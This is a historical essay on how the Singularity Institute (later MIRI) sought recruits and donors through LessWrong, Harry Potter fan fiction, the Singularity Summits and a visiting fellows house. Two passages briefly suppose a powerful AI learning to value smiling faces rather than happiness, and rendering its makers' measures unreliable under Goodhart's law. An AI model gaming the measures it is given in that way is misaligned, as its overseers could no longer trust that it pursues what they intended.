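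In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky drew on an earlier essay about words to consider whether programmers could teach the AI by example instead of writing a rule. A two-by-two black-and-white image has four pixels, which allow 2⁴, or 16, different images. A concept divides the images into those that fit it and those that don't, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible concepts. An image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, which allow 2^65,536 images and 2^(2^65,536) concepts.

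A learner with no preference among these concepts could be sure which one its teacher meant only after seeing every image, correctly labelled. Real learners need far fewer examples because they favour some ways of generalising over others, a tendency called inductive bias. What an AI learns from photographs of happy people therefore depends on its biases as well as the photographs. It might learn to value smiling faces, including drawings of them, rather than happiness.

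The counting argument proves that examples alone cannot determine which concept a system learns, but not that the system will learn the wrong one. Image-recognition programs have since learned thousands of everyday categories from a tiny fraction of the possible images, so their biases often match human ones well enough for that task. A system could also learn to recognise what people value without being motivated by it, and the counting argument doesn't address that possibility.

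By this point a regular reader had accepted several of the steps for reasons unrelated to AI. Yudkowsky was open about his purpose. In a comment under *Fake Utility Functions*, he said that he was gradually giving readers "the ability to understand what the Friendly AI problem is", and denied that he was building up to a grand conclusion. A year later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that he had devoted several sequences to one point, that programmers should not give an AI a list of things they happen to think are good.

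The blogger nameandnature was a partly persuaded reader, who thought the reasoning essays were valuable even for people who found the AI ideas silly. The blogger instinctively found those ideas "far-fetched" but was unsure whether to dismiss them, since that reaction might itself be a bias. The Institute wanted readers to have this kind of doubt, but a reader who has learned to distrust a sceptical reaction may also accept a bad argument. The blogger saw this danger, admitting to a habit of adopting the beliefs of very clever people, and complained that the self-taught Yudkowsky sometimes missed standard objections to his position. The blogger was also unsure what Yudkowsky was trying to conclude in the morality essays, which mattered most to the case about AI.

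### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, the founder of Overcoming Bias, was one of the strongest critics of Yudkowsky's views on AI. In November and December 2008 they argued on the blog about the intelligence explosion, which they called "foom". The exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools. Its staff will use the tools to improve each other's tools, keeping the best versions secret until the company can take over most industries. Such bursts of mutual improvement do happen, but Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of starting another.

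Hanson then gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better tools, including better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. If a small group with a head start could pull away from everyone else, this team should have. Instead Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson attributed this to good tools needing thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should be different.

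Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human brain, which had given one species control of the planet. He attributed the difference to what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes a means of producing more. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't change their brains. An AI that made itself more intelligent would improve the designer as well as the tools.

They agreed on many of the factors that decide how far a winner gets ahead. A few crucial design choices would widen the gap, while leaks of information and shared standards would narrow it. Hanson thought that leaks had spread the gains from farming and industry fairly widely, and expected this to continue. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI would come from a few deep insights that one team could keep to itself, or from many small ones that would spread.

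The answer mattered to the Institute because, if Hanson was right, a small private team had little chance of building the first superintelligence, however good its recruits. Yudkowsky was trying to find those recruits on a blog whose other main author, Hanson, was disputing the reason for having them. This is good evidence that the blog allowed real disagreement. Neither man persuaded the other, and they debated the question again in person in 2011.

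### How LessWrong worked

Overcoming Bias had depended on two writers, and Yudkowsky wanted more people to contribute. He first planned LessWrong as a place where readers would write and vote on posts, with editors promoting the best ones to Overcoming Bias, but the two sites soon separated. LessWrong opened in test form in February 2009, Yudkowsky moved his old essays there, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky hoped to build a lasting culture of clear thinking that would free him to return to AI research and keep supplying new researchers.

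The site ran on code from the discussion site Reddit. Yudkowsky (2009) set out the rules in *About Less Wrong* and later updated them. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and the votes gave each author a score called karma. A vote on a main post was worth 10 points and a vote on a comment 1 point. Members needed 20 points to publish on the main page and 2 to post in a separate discussion area. By default, the site hid comments with a score of −3 or lower. To stop people from voting everything down, it limited each member's downvotes to four times that member's karma. Editors still chose which posts appeared on the front page.

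Participation rose quickly despite the initial silence on AI. In *Less Wrong*, a progress report from April 2009, Yudkowsky counted 12,428 comments on 113 articles, about 110 each. Members had posted 100 of those articles since 5 March, when the site began letting anyone with more than 20 points publish. He had not realised how much having to get posts approved had held people back on Overcoming Bias. The highest-scoring post was by Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk. Scott Alexander, who wrote as Yvain, had become one of the most popular authors.

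Several readers replied that the voting rewarded agreement. One member, Marshall, thought "the pressure to conform is high", and said he had deleted his account after Yudkowsky told him he was not ready to comment. Another member defended the system, arguing that well-written dissent gained votes and that dissent did worse than agreement only when both were badly written. Even by that account, voters held dissenters to a higher standard. Yudkowsky wanted to test separate buttons for agreement and quality. One member had already written a browser extension that hid authors' names and scores so that people would judge each comment for themselves.

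Readers also met in person. Hanson held Overcoming Bias meetups in so many cities that the economist Bryan Caplan jokingly asked on Econlib whether he should stop. By late 2011, 231 respondents to a LessWrong survey had been to one of that site's meetups.

At its height, LessWrong had more than 15,000 pageviews a day, nearly twice the traffic of Overcoming Bias when Yudkowsky wrote there. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013. Many of the best-known members then moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, joined other projects or started their own blogs, as Alexander did in February 2013. According to the EA Forum, activity in 2015 was a fraction of what it had been. A full-time team relaunched the site in 2017.

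### Who the readers were

Alexander surveyed the site's users in 2009 and published the answers in *Survey Results*. A second survey followed in late 2011.

| | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 |
| Men | 96% | 89% |
| Mean age | 27 | 27 |
| Median guess for the year of the Singularity | 2067 | 2080 |
| Average stated chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills over 90% of people | 73% | 68% |

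The 2012 survey had 1,195 responses and the 2013 survey had 1,636. The organisers posted each questionnaire on the site and counted whoever chose to fill it in. Keen members were probably more likely to respond, and nobody knew how many readers ignored it, so the growth in responses is only a rough guide to the growth in readers. In 2011, 165 people said they had no karma and another 406 skipped the question, so Alexander could identify only 519 respondents who had definitely posted.

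About a third of the 2011 respondents worked in or studied computer science. Another 174 were in the hard sciences and 43 in AI, but only 15 were mathematicians, the people Yudkowsky most needed for his theory. That was few after five years of writing, although the Institute had started in 2006 with only three collaborators on the theory. The pool may also have been larger than 15, because 43 per cent of respondents were students and some could still have moved into mathematics. Almost a quarter had read nearly all of the Sequences.

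The 2009 survey also asked whose view of the Singularity people preferred. Of the 166 respondents, 85 chose Yudkowsky's, 29 chose Hanson's and 52 did not take a side. Those who chose favoured Yudkowsky by almost three to one, but they were readers who had followed him to his own site.

Reading about AI did not make most people rank it as the most worrying existential risk. In the 2011 survey, an engineered pandemic came first with 194 votes and unfriendly AI came second with 180, or 16.5 per cent of respondents. One commenter thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute. Another replied that if 83.5 per cent had chosen AI, critics would have called it groupthink. Someone could take AI very seriously and still fear a pandemic more, so the vote does not measure how many readers accepted the Institute's argument.

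Respondents to the 2011 survey also took a small test of reasoning. They estimated when Isaac Newton published his *Principia* and how likely their answers were to be close enough. Their average confidence was 34 per cent, and 42 per cent of them were close enough. Their confidence matched their accuracy better than that of a group from the general public, but that group had answered different questions. Of the LessWrong users who claimed complete certainty, 29 per cent were wrong. Even a better result could not have shown that the essays were responsible, since people who are already careful with probabilities are more likely to enjoy a site about them.

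### Harry Potter as an introduction

On 28 February 2010 Yudkowsky published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In his version of J. K. Rowling's story, a scientist raised Harry, who investigates magic by forming and testing hypotheses. The lessons were much the same as in the Sequences, but people could read the book for its plot. He finished it in March 2015.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* quickly brought people to LessWrong. In the 2011 survey, 196 respondents said the novel had led them to the site, which was 18 per cent of the total and about a quarter of those who had arrived after the Overcoming Bias years. Only other blogs, taken together, had sent more people, with 259, of whom 18 came from the largest single source, Common Sense Atheism.

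The novel was Yudkowsky's private project, but MIRI kept him on salary while he wrote new chapters. In 2013 it also gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies. The paperback stopped in the middle of chapter 17, so readers who wanted to continue would start at that chapter online. Chapter 17 had noticeably more visits than the chapters around it, and Muehlhauser guessed from this that the paperback was sending 100 to 400 people to the website each month. The top of that range could not have lasted long unless many copies had several readers, because 400 people a month is 4,800 a year, almost twice the 2,500 copies.

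MIRI's small websites about AI did worse. Friendly-AI.com had about 50 visitors a month in 2013, and IntelligenceExplosion.com had 2,336. But MIRI had expected them to get little traffic and had put far less effort into them.

Muehlhauser based his report that the novel was a more common first contact than the Sequences on informal questions to people who had already helped, who were sometimes recalling events from years earlier. Timing may also have favoured the novel. It was still appearing in 2013, while Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences in 2009, so many of the people the Sequences moved to help had probably done so before 2011, when Muehlhauser arrived and could start asking.

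MIRI later put similar questions to nearly everyone who had donated more than $3,000 in 2013, and four of them had first come across MIRI through the novel. This more systematic check confirms that the novel reached some serious donors, but it can't show whether they would have found MIRI without it.

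## The Singularity Summits, 2006–2012

The Singularity Summit was the Institute's annual conference, which it started in 2006 with Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote popular books about the future. Anyone could attend a Summit in a weekend, while reading the Sequences took months. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences to train readers, some of whom might later do research, whereas the Summit's organisers wanted to attract well-known speakers, wealthy guests and reporters. A press release for the Summit advertised talks by "cutting-edge researchers" and a chance to "network with strategic business leaders" (Singularity Summit, 2009).

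The fullest case for the conference comes from *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of the Institute's tax forms. *SIAI* argues that good press coverage makes strange ideas familiar, so experts who had feared ridicule would be more willing to work on them. Attendees could also meet others who might fund or join the work, and recordings of the talks reached hundreds of thousands of viewers online. The writer had decided to donate by the end, and admitted that most benefits of a conference come later and are hard to measure.

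The Summit drew people who were interested in future technology. Muehlhauser later blamed the poor results of the Institute's early appeals on selecting people by that same interest, which the blogs were supposed to avoid. From late 2006, the Institute was using both approaches at once.

Timelines gives the dates of all seven Summits, and *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an encyclopaedia article, gives several of the venues.

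| Date | Place | Admission, attendance and money |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford University | Free |
| 8–9 September 2007 | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | Free; cost $101,577 to run |
| 25 October 2008 | Montgomery Theater, San Jose | First Summit with an entry fee |
| 3–4 October 2009 | 92nd Street Y, New York | About 800 people; $498 for the weekend |
| 14–15 August 2010 | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco | First Summit to make a surplus |
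| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | – |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Last Summit under the Institute |

By December 2012 the Institute was telling hosts such as IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, that the Summit attracted about 1,000 people a year and coverage in TIME, Wired and The New York Times. Speakers included the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Sebastian Thrun and Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, the Institute's 2011 appeal for funds, lists among the 2010 speakers James Randi, a magician who exposed false claims of the paranormal, and Irene Pepperberg, who studies intelligence in parrots. Smaller Summits also took place in Australia and Salt Lake City.

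### New York, October 2009

The best outside record of a Summit is by Ari Schulman, who blogged from the 2009 conference for The New Atlantis (2009). He was a sceptic who had written the essay "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers", and he missed or skipped a few of the talks.

Anna Salamon of the Institute opened the first day with a talk on the promise and dangers of AI. Anders Sandberg followed with a plan for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy works like the original. A chemist discussed DNA, an economist discussed IQ, and the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter presented mathematical theories of intelligence. Schulman found most of the talks dry and too short for their level of detail. He suspected that many speakers had reused earlier talks and added a few remarks about the Singularity.

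The reporter thought the best talk of the day "far and away" was by the philosopher David Chalmers, on whether the Singularity would happen. He did not try to summarise Gary Drescher's dense lecture on game theory and how to make the best choice, which he says "wasn't especially relevant to the Singularity" in The New Atlantis' *Gregory Benford on living longer* (2009), a page that collects his posts. Yet decision theory was one of the Institute's main research subjects, because a self-improving AI would need a sound way of choosing. His remark suggests that someone could attend both days without learning of this connection.

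Kurzweil closed the first day. The master of ceremonies introduced him as the reason everyone was there, and Schulman thought there was some truth in that. Kurzweil commented on the other speakers instead of giving a prepared talk. The New Atlantis reported that he ran twenty minutes over and was the only speaker that day to exceed his time.

On the second day Thiel argued that the economy depends on rapid technological progress. Lenders give credit because they expect growth, so without it many of their loans turn out to be mistakes. He thought the country was in a technology crisis more than a housing crisis. His audience included two London hedge fund managers, who told Forbes (2009) that they had flown in because the Singularity was vital to their long-term investments.

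Yudkowsky had about twenty minutes to present the case he had spent two years building on the blog. He went through common errors of judgement and applied them to human extinction. For example, people struggle to grasp its scale, and nobody remembers an earlier case. He ended by asking why the country spent millions on football and so little on threats to its existence. Schulman found him condescending, and objected in The New Atlantis that people disagree about which threats are real, that settling such disagreements is the purpose of politics, and that a society which spent everything on survival would forget what it was living for. The last objection doesn't apply, since Yudkowsky had not proposed spending everything, but the first does, because he had no time to show that AI was among the real threats.

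Salamon spoke last. She urged people to make rough calculations before deciding what to work on. Her example for AI used a 7 per cent risk and about 7 billion lives affected. Schulman took the 7 per cent to be the chance of the world ending. On that reading, the expected loss is 0.07 × 7 billion, or 490 million lives, so even a small reduction in the risk would save many lives in expectation. She concluded that people should think hard about the Singularity and fund AI research and the Institute. In his New Atlantis report, Schulman called this "a very underwhelming end". The calculation depends almost entirely on the 7 per cent figure, and by his account she went through the numbers too fast for anyone to judge that figure.

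The blog post *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) quotes at length his closing verdict that the organisers ran the event smoothly but chose the wrong format. People wanted to talk to the speakers and to each other, and many complained that they had no chance to ask questions. Some had previously known others who shared their interest only through the internet. He concluded that this was a movement with goals to achieve, and that lectures suited it badly. For a group trying to recruit, the conversations during breaks may well have been more useful than the talks.

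The audience was as male as LessWrong's. A columnist for National Review estimated it at about 800 people, "north of 95 percent male". He was the kind of outsider the Summit was supposed to win over, and it moved him from 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 (complete disbelief in the Singularity) to 10 (complete faith). His report covered driverless cars, lost jobs, Thiel's economics and Kurzweil, whom he called the star performer, but it did not mention the danger of superintelligent AI or the need to design it safely.

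### What the Summits earned

Ticket sales and sponsorship roughly kept pace with the conference's rising cost. In February 2011 Institute staff told Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive". According to his published notes of the conversation, the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel.

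The Summit was a large event for a charity of the Institute's size. If all 800 people in New York had paid $498, tickets would have brought in almost $400,000, compared with the Institute's gross receipts of $631,794 for all of 2009. The true figure was certainly lower, because speakers and reporters do not usually pay. Even so, the two-day event may have accounted for a substantial part of the Institute's annual income and spending.

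In its announcement of the 2010 Summit, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the Institute told buyers that a ticket was a tax-deductible donation and that almost all of it would support research and academic work. That is hard to reconcile with a slight surplus, unless sponsors paid nearly all of the event's costs.

The surplus may not have been a real gain either. In its review of fundraising in 2013, MIRI said that some supporters had donated less, or not at all, because they had bought tickets. A few tens of thousands of dollars in lost donations could have cancelled a small profit. The conference also took staff time, but the accounts do not show how much.

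The Summit also seems to have introduced few of the later donors. In MIRI's 2013 survey of its larger donors, 21 of about 35 respondents had first found the Institute through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong. Another four came through the Harry Potter novel, and the remaining ten or so came through all other sources, including the Summit. The survey would not show whether someone who found the Institute through the blog decided to give only after meeting its staff at a Summit. It also left out people who had given in earlier years and stopped.

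At least one volunteer, Ethan Dickinson, followed such a path. He discovered rationality through the Harry Potter novel, and after several years of growing interest he transcribed the videos of the 2012 Summit for the Institute. Julia Galef's talk on training people to make rational decisions moved him to tears.

### Famous speakers and few endorsements

The Summit had already attracted Karnofsky's interest without resolving his doubts about the Institute. In June 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog (2010) that he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but that he would attend that year's Summit and encouraged other interested people to go. Eight months later, he told the staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with the Institute, for example as Summit speakers, but "few explicitly endorse your mission and capability to follow through on it".

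He was right that a speaker's presence is weak evidence of support. Someone may accept an invitation for the audience or the publicity, and several of the 2009 speakers barely touched on the Institute's concerns. In reply, the staff cited Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Thiel had started giving before the first Summit. The staff said Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal of their ideas and found nobody. Neither endorsement owed much to the conference's prestige.

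Chalmers is a better example of a Summit speaker who took up the subject. He spoke in October 2009 and then published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", a paper the Institute said it had helped him write. The paper led to an issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and to plans for a book of responses. This was the kind of academic attention Karnofsky found lacking, although a philosopher can think an argument is worth discussing without believing that a particular charity should act on it. The founders of the AI company DeepMind also met Thiel, who became an early investor, through the 2010 Summit.

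### Whose Singularity?

Kurzweil attracted large audiences, but his idea of the Singularity differed from the Institute's. He expected many technologies to keep improving exponentially until people merged with their machines. He acknowledged dangers but was mostly hopeful. According to The New Atlantis, he said at the 2009 Summit that if everything was going to hell, the growing technologies of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "will save us". The Institute expected disaster unless someone first solved the problem of Friendly AI. Listeners who agreed with Kurzweil had little reason to give money to the Institute, because he thought progress was already heading in the right direction.

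The Institute's president, Michael Vassar, did not always make the difference clear. At a reception for the 2010 Summit, he told a reporter there were only two possible futures, according to The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*. In one, people would never die, and in the other, robots would kill the reporter "and everyone you love". That line contains the Institute's warning, but it also sounds like the science fiction the academic speakers were there to offset. Readers of Schulman's posts had already compared the Singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect believers to rise to heaven.

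Singularity University made the confusion worse. Kurzweil co-founded it and became its chancellor. From 2009, at a NASA research park in California, it taught students and business leaders how to use fast-moving technologies, from medicine to energy, to solve large problems. *The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 essay on the two organisations, reports that Yudkowsky called this "technoyay", and that some graduates said they had been "at Singularity last week", as one might speak of Harvard. The Institute now shared the name "Singularity" with a better-connected organisation that wanted to speed up the technologies the Institute worried about.

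### The sale

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit. It also acquired the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org, and the Institute agreed to change its name. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. The Institute would still co-produce the Summit in some later years. Neither organisation gave the price in its announcement.

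The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. Explaining the choice, MIRI (2013) said that researchers it had consulted could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The researchers may also have been thinking of other names, but the remark suggests that the old name had made hiring harder, just as the Institute was starting to look for mathematicians.

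Some supporters were glad to see the conference go. Timelines quotes one, Joshua Fox, who thought the Summit had always been off-topic and "more SU-like than SI-like", referring to Singularity University and the Singularity Institute. Singularity University did not continue the original tradition. EA Global, the main conference series of effective altruism, took on some of the Summit's character. Amy Willey Labenz, who had produced the Summits from 2010 to 2012, organised EA Global in some years.

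The sale raised money for research, which the Summit itself had hardly done. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of building a movement had produced enough potential recruits, and that the Institute could now hire researchers if it could afford them. The Institute would put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and would not use that fund for daily operations or other programmes.

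Singularity University paid over several years. MIRI's review of its 2013 fundraising did not include this income because it counted only donations and grants. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (July 2015) said the payments had "recently concluded" but did not mention a separate fund. The payments, a large gift from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and new grants allowed MIRI to keep expanding its research. MIRI had three full-time Friendly AI researchers by the spring of 2014, so it was spending money on the fund's stated purpose, but the public record does not show whether it paid them from the Summit money or kept that money separate as it had promised.

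## Summer interns and visiting fellows, 2008–2011

From 2008 the Institute invited some of its readers to live with the staff for weeks or months and help with their projects. Until then, most readers who wanted to help could only donate or volunteer online. The Summits were weekends of lectures that left the audience little time to talk. *SIAI* dates the first summer intern programme to 2008 and the Visiting Fellows programme to 2009.

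### An easier way in

In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, in the San Francisco Bay Area. One of them, a software developer from Sweden, had worried about not being talented enough to contribute, but spent five weeks of holiday there. The developer worked on the Summit's website, helped with papers, and continued work on The Uncertain Future, a website that uses visitors' estimates of various factors to calculate when human-level AI might arrive.

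The Institute then began taking visitors all year round. Anna Salamon announced this on LessWrong in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009), and a supporter, Thomas McCabe, posted the call to the old SL4 mailing list on 1 December. Applicants sent an email explaining their interest and describing their skills, with evidence. If the staff liked the email, they might ask for more. Accepted applicants stayed for one week to three months. The Institute paid for room and board, and for flights if necessary, but the call offered no other money.

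Yudkowsky had written his 2003 recruitment essay partly to scare people away. Salamon wrote that more than one "brilliant, capable person" had failed to contact the Institute for fear of not being good enough, and she told readers, "Let us be the one to say 'no'." She argued that the Institute would lose more by missing a capable applicant than by spending a little time reading an extra application. At least 19 people wrote to her. The 2003 essay had discouraged one of them, who applied after all. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that his essay described the final programming team, not every job at the Institute, and that Salamon could work with a much wider range of people than he could.

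The call asked for people who got things done, aspired to be rational and were passionate about reducing existential risk. "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" was a bonus, but so were management experience, extraversion, web design and a legal background. These requirements suited an organisation that needed staff of all kinds, but Yudkowsky's plan depended on finding a few exceptional theorists. An announcement for the summer of 2010 did encourage people who tended to win mathematics competitions. One reader, who had taught high-school students, warned that those who were good at competitions and little else often tackled only problems they were confident they could solve. That habit would not suit research on Friendly AI, a problem nobody could be confident of solving.

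Another reader asked why the Institute was recruiting from a "predominantly amateur talent pool" like LessWrong rather than from Google, Intel or IBM. Yudkowsky argued in the same discussion that people trying to build general AI were working on a different problem from Friendly AI, so their experience would be less useful. The terms also made it hard for professionals to come. One reader wrote that an unpaid month away from work would be hard to manage. Under the Institute's announcement *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011), a commenter who knew the programme later wrote that most of the fellows so far had been students or unemployed. The commenter had also heard from a friend that the fellows did not seem very practical, but thought this less true of the summer visitors, some of whom were students. This is second-hand gossip, though it is consistent with the terms the Institute offered.

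### Life in the house

The most detailed account of how a reader became a fellow is Kaj Sotala's interview with Mike Blume, another fellow, in *Travel diary, days 38-47*. Blume was studying for a doctorate in particle physics. A web comic led him to Reddit, where he found links to Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. He was still a Christian, and the essays on self-deception made him admit that he had stopped thinking about the arguments against his faith because he was afraid of where they led. He later posted on LessWrong, but was only vaguely aware that Yudkowsky worked on AI.

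Salamon then came through Santa Barbara, where Blume was living, and proposed a LessWrong meetup. The next day she talked to him about existential risk. As he remembered her argument, billions of people could die, so someone with one chance in a thousand of preventing those deaths did as much good as someone certain to save millions. He asked his department for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara.

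Blume's story is close to what Yudkowsky had planned. The essays came first and didn't require an interest in AI, and by the time Blume heard the case about extinction, he was ready to act on it. But it took a private conversation to persuade him, and the Institute had very few people who could hold one. The argument also had a gap, because the multiplication works only if a graduate student really has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving humanity, which is an enormous amount of influence.

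At the house, Blume tried to find work that suited him. He helped with the mathematics for an economics paper, but decided that other people were much more productive at writing papers. He then looked after the computers, setting up a private copy of LessWrong for discussing projects and a network for people working elsewhere. By the spring of 2010 Blume, who had given up his doctorate, was looking for a programming job because he thought a steady salary would let him pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns.

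The fellows cooked for one another and talked at all hours. When Blume arrived, the house had one car, which only Salamon could drive, so he learned to drive at 24. People were largely free to choose what they worked on, which Sotala found difficult at first but came to prefer. The house had recently introduced a points system to show which projects were most valuable. According to Blume, Michael Vassar compared the house to a university. Blume thought its main purpose was to make people more capable, more rational and more aware of how hard it is to deal with existential risks. He also wanted it to start a community of such people, who would keep working on those risks and find solutions nobody had thought of yet.

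Much of the work was odd jobs. One visitor, who spent a month there in 2010, taught someone to program in C, helped write a grant application to the National Science Foundation, proofread, and prepared for the Summit. The visitor also drafted a paper on AI and Goodhart's law, a rule from economics that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. For example, unemployment may be low when inflation is high, but the pattern can disappear when a central bank raises inflation to create jobs. A powerful AI could likewise make any measure its makers gave it unreliable.

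Another visitor, who stayed for two weeks, said the benefits were writing a LessWrong post among people who thought this a good use of time, learning about AI risk, and getting to know the people involved. The visitor added that Yudkowsky had nothing to do with the programme and probably didn't know about the visit. A commenter on LessWrong likewise described the AI research of Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff as separate from the fellows' work. Yudkowsky hoped his writing would attract someone younger and more gifted. The house was the most likely place for such a person to turn up, but he was relying on others to notice them.

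The fellows produced some research. *SIAI* lists the papers and talks of 2009, many by permanent staff. Four papers, including "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence" by Carl Shulman and Henrik Jonsson, went to two conferences on computing and philosophy. Peter de Blanc, then a visiting fellow, wrote a paper on expected utility in idealised AI systems. By early 2011 the fellows were trying to model what it would mean for an AI to be friendly, and to formalise updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. They were also asking what the absence of visible aliens implied about humanity's chances of colonising the stars.

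A LessWrong reader who had been interested in decision theory for years wrote that it used to be hard to find anyone to discuss it with, but that it had become popular because people now saw it as a matter of existential risk. The reader found it strange that curiosity alone had not been enough to interest them.

### What the programme cost

In February 2011 Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, and some colleagues gave Karnofsky the only detailed cost figures, during the conversation in which Karnofsky also questioned the Institute's credibility. The fellows cost about $15,000 a month, which would have come to $180,000 over twelve months, or 36 per cent of the Institute's annual spending of about $500,000. Yudkowsky's salary was $80,000 and Salamon's was $36,000.

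The notes give two contradictory accounts of who received money. In the first, all the fellows and Murray got room, board and $1,500 a month. In the second, two sentences later, only Murray, de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk got the $1,500, and everyone else got just room and board. The second is more likely, because it agrees with Salamon's call and because stipends for ten people would have used up the whole $15,000 before the Institute paid any rent. The three stipends would then have come to $54,000 a year. De Blanc was a research fellow by then, so the 36 per cent probably includes some ordinary research pay as well as the cost of putting up visitors.

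The staff also told Karnofsky that the programme had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations", but they did not list the gifts. If the fellows had brought in $180,000, enough to cover twelve months at $15,000 each, that would have been 40 to 72 per cent of the $250,000 to $450,000 that the Institute had received over the previous year from sources other than Peter Thiel. The programme may have cost less, since it did not necessarily spend $15,000 every month. Some of the donors would probably have given anyway, because anyone willing to move into the house was already a keen supporter.

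Even so, the visits helped create donors. The Swedish developer returned to the house in late 2009, looked for a software job in the area and planned to donate part of the salary. The two-week visitor intended to earn as much as possible in another field and give some of it away, and Blume wanted to pay for interns. The Institute knew it was recruiting donors as well as researchers. *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, a 2011 announcement of a shorter course, said that the Institute was paying because it needed people who could do research, fund it or "otherwise exert influence toward good outcomes". It also called the old fellows programme fruitful.

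### Who stayed

Luke Muehlhauser, the programme's most important recruit, arrived in 2011 and was running the Institute by November. He soon began organising and teaching, and in August the Institute asked LessWrong readers for money to employ him. The appeal, *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI*, used his LessWrong username. It listed work he could do full-time, such as writing introductions to AI risk and giving talks at universities and technology companies. Salamon vouched for his ability to finish projects.

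Louie Helm was taking over Blume's computer work at the house in the spring of 2010. MIRI's July 2012 newsletter lists him as director of development, in charge of fundraising. De Blanc moved from visiting fellow to research fellow, but he was not a new find, since he had already worked with Yudkowsky on Friendly AI in 2006.

The programme therefore gave the Institute two of its managers and helped it keep a researcher it already knew. It is not known to have found a new mathematician for the Friendly AI team by 2011. These three people are too few to judge the programme by, because 15 came in the first summer alone and many others followed. Some stayed involved without working on AI. Blume, for example, went into software, and according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, he later sat on the board of the training organisation that grew out of the Institute's courses.

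### The Rationality Boot Camp

The fellows programme ended in March 2011. The Institute planned to replace it that summer with a ten-week course, with lessons six days a week, and would again pay for room, board and flights. Murray described the course in *Rationality Boot Camp* as the start of what universities would offer "if they actually wanted to teach you how to think". Participants would practise betting at the right odds and learning from what other people knew. They would also meditate, learn to draw, and do "Rejection Therapy", which meant making requests they expected people to refuse. Some would finish at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. The organisers promised to compare different exercises on the participants and record which worked best.

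The Sequences were meant to change how people think by giving them something to read. The camp was based on the idea that reading was not enough because reasoning is a skill people have to practise. This was a sensible guess, but nobody had a tested way of teaching that skill. A reader called Vaniver calculated that an army-style timetable would involve 660 hours of training, compared with 42 hours of teaching in a standard college course, and advised the Institute to try one week first. Other readers could not leave a job or a family for ten weeks. Some asked if they could refuse an exercise, and Murray was considering giving each person a fixed number of "outs".

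The Institute did add a one-week "minicamp" with 25 places, which ran from 28 May to 4 June 2011, just before the longer course.

*The first four days* (Faben, 2011) is a diary of the Boot Camp. In one game, each person privately guessed the answer to a trivia question, heard everyone else's guess and reasons, and then guessed again. The aim was to feel what it is like to change one's mind by the right amount. Faben noticed a tendency to change too little, but the group kept no proper records of the guesses. In another game, pairs had to defend their answers heatedly to notice what making excuses feels like. Faben and a partner could not do it, because neither could pretend to care about something they could look up in seconds. Asking strangers to swap T-shirts was fun but did not seem useful. Muehlhauser had people try to hold eye contact for 15 minutes, and Faben looked away five times.

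Faben found an exercise in separating the real reasons for a belief from the justifications one gives for it more successful, calling it "quite illuminating". Faben enjoyed the company of ten bright housemates but did not yet expect to learn much from the lessons. Faben had already read all of LessWrong, so the early classes may have been more useful to newcomers. The diary covers only the first few days.

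Salamon replied that they were running the camp mostly to learn how to run such programmes, and that they welcomed criticism. She suggested that Faben throw himself into the exercises before judging them, since it is hard to change how you think while worrying about looking silly. This was reasonable advice to a student, but it made the exercises harder to test. She also wrote that if the camp worked, it would work through participants "actively shaping it", a belief that lets an organiser blame any poor result on the student.

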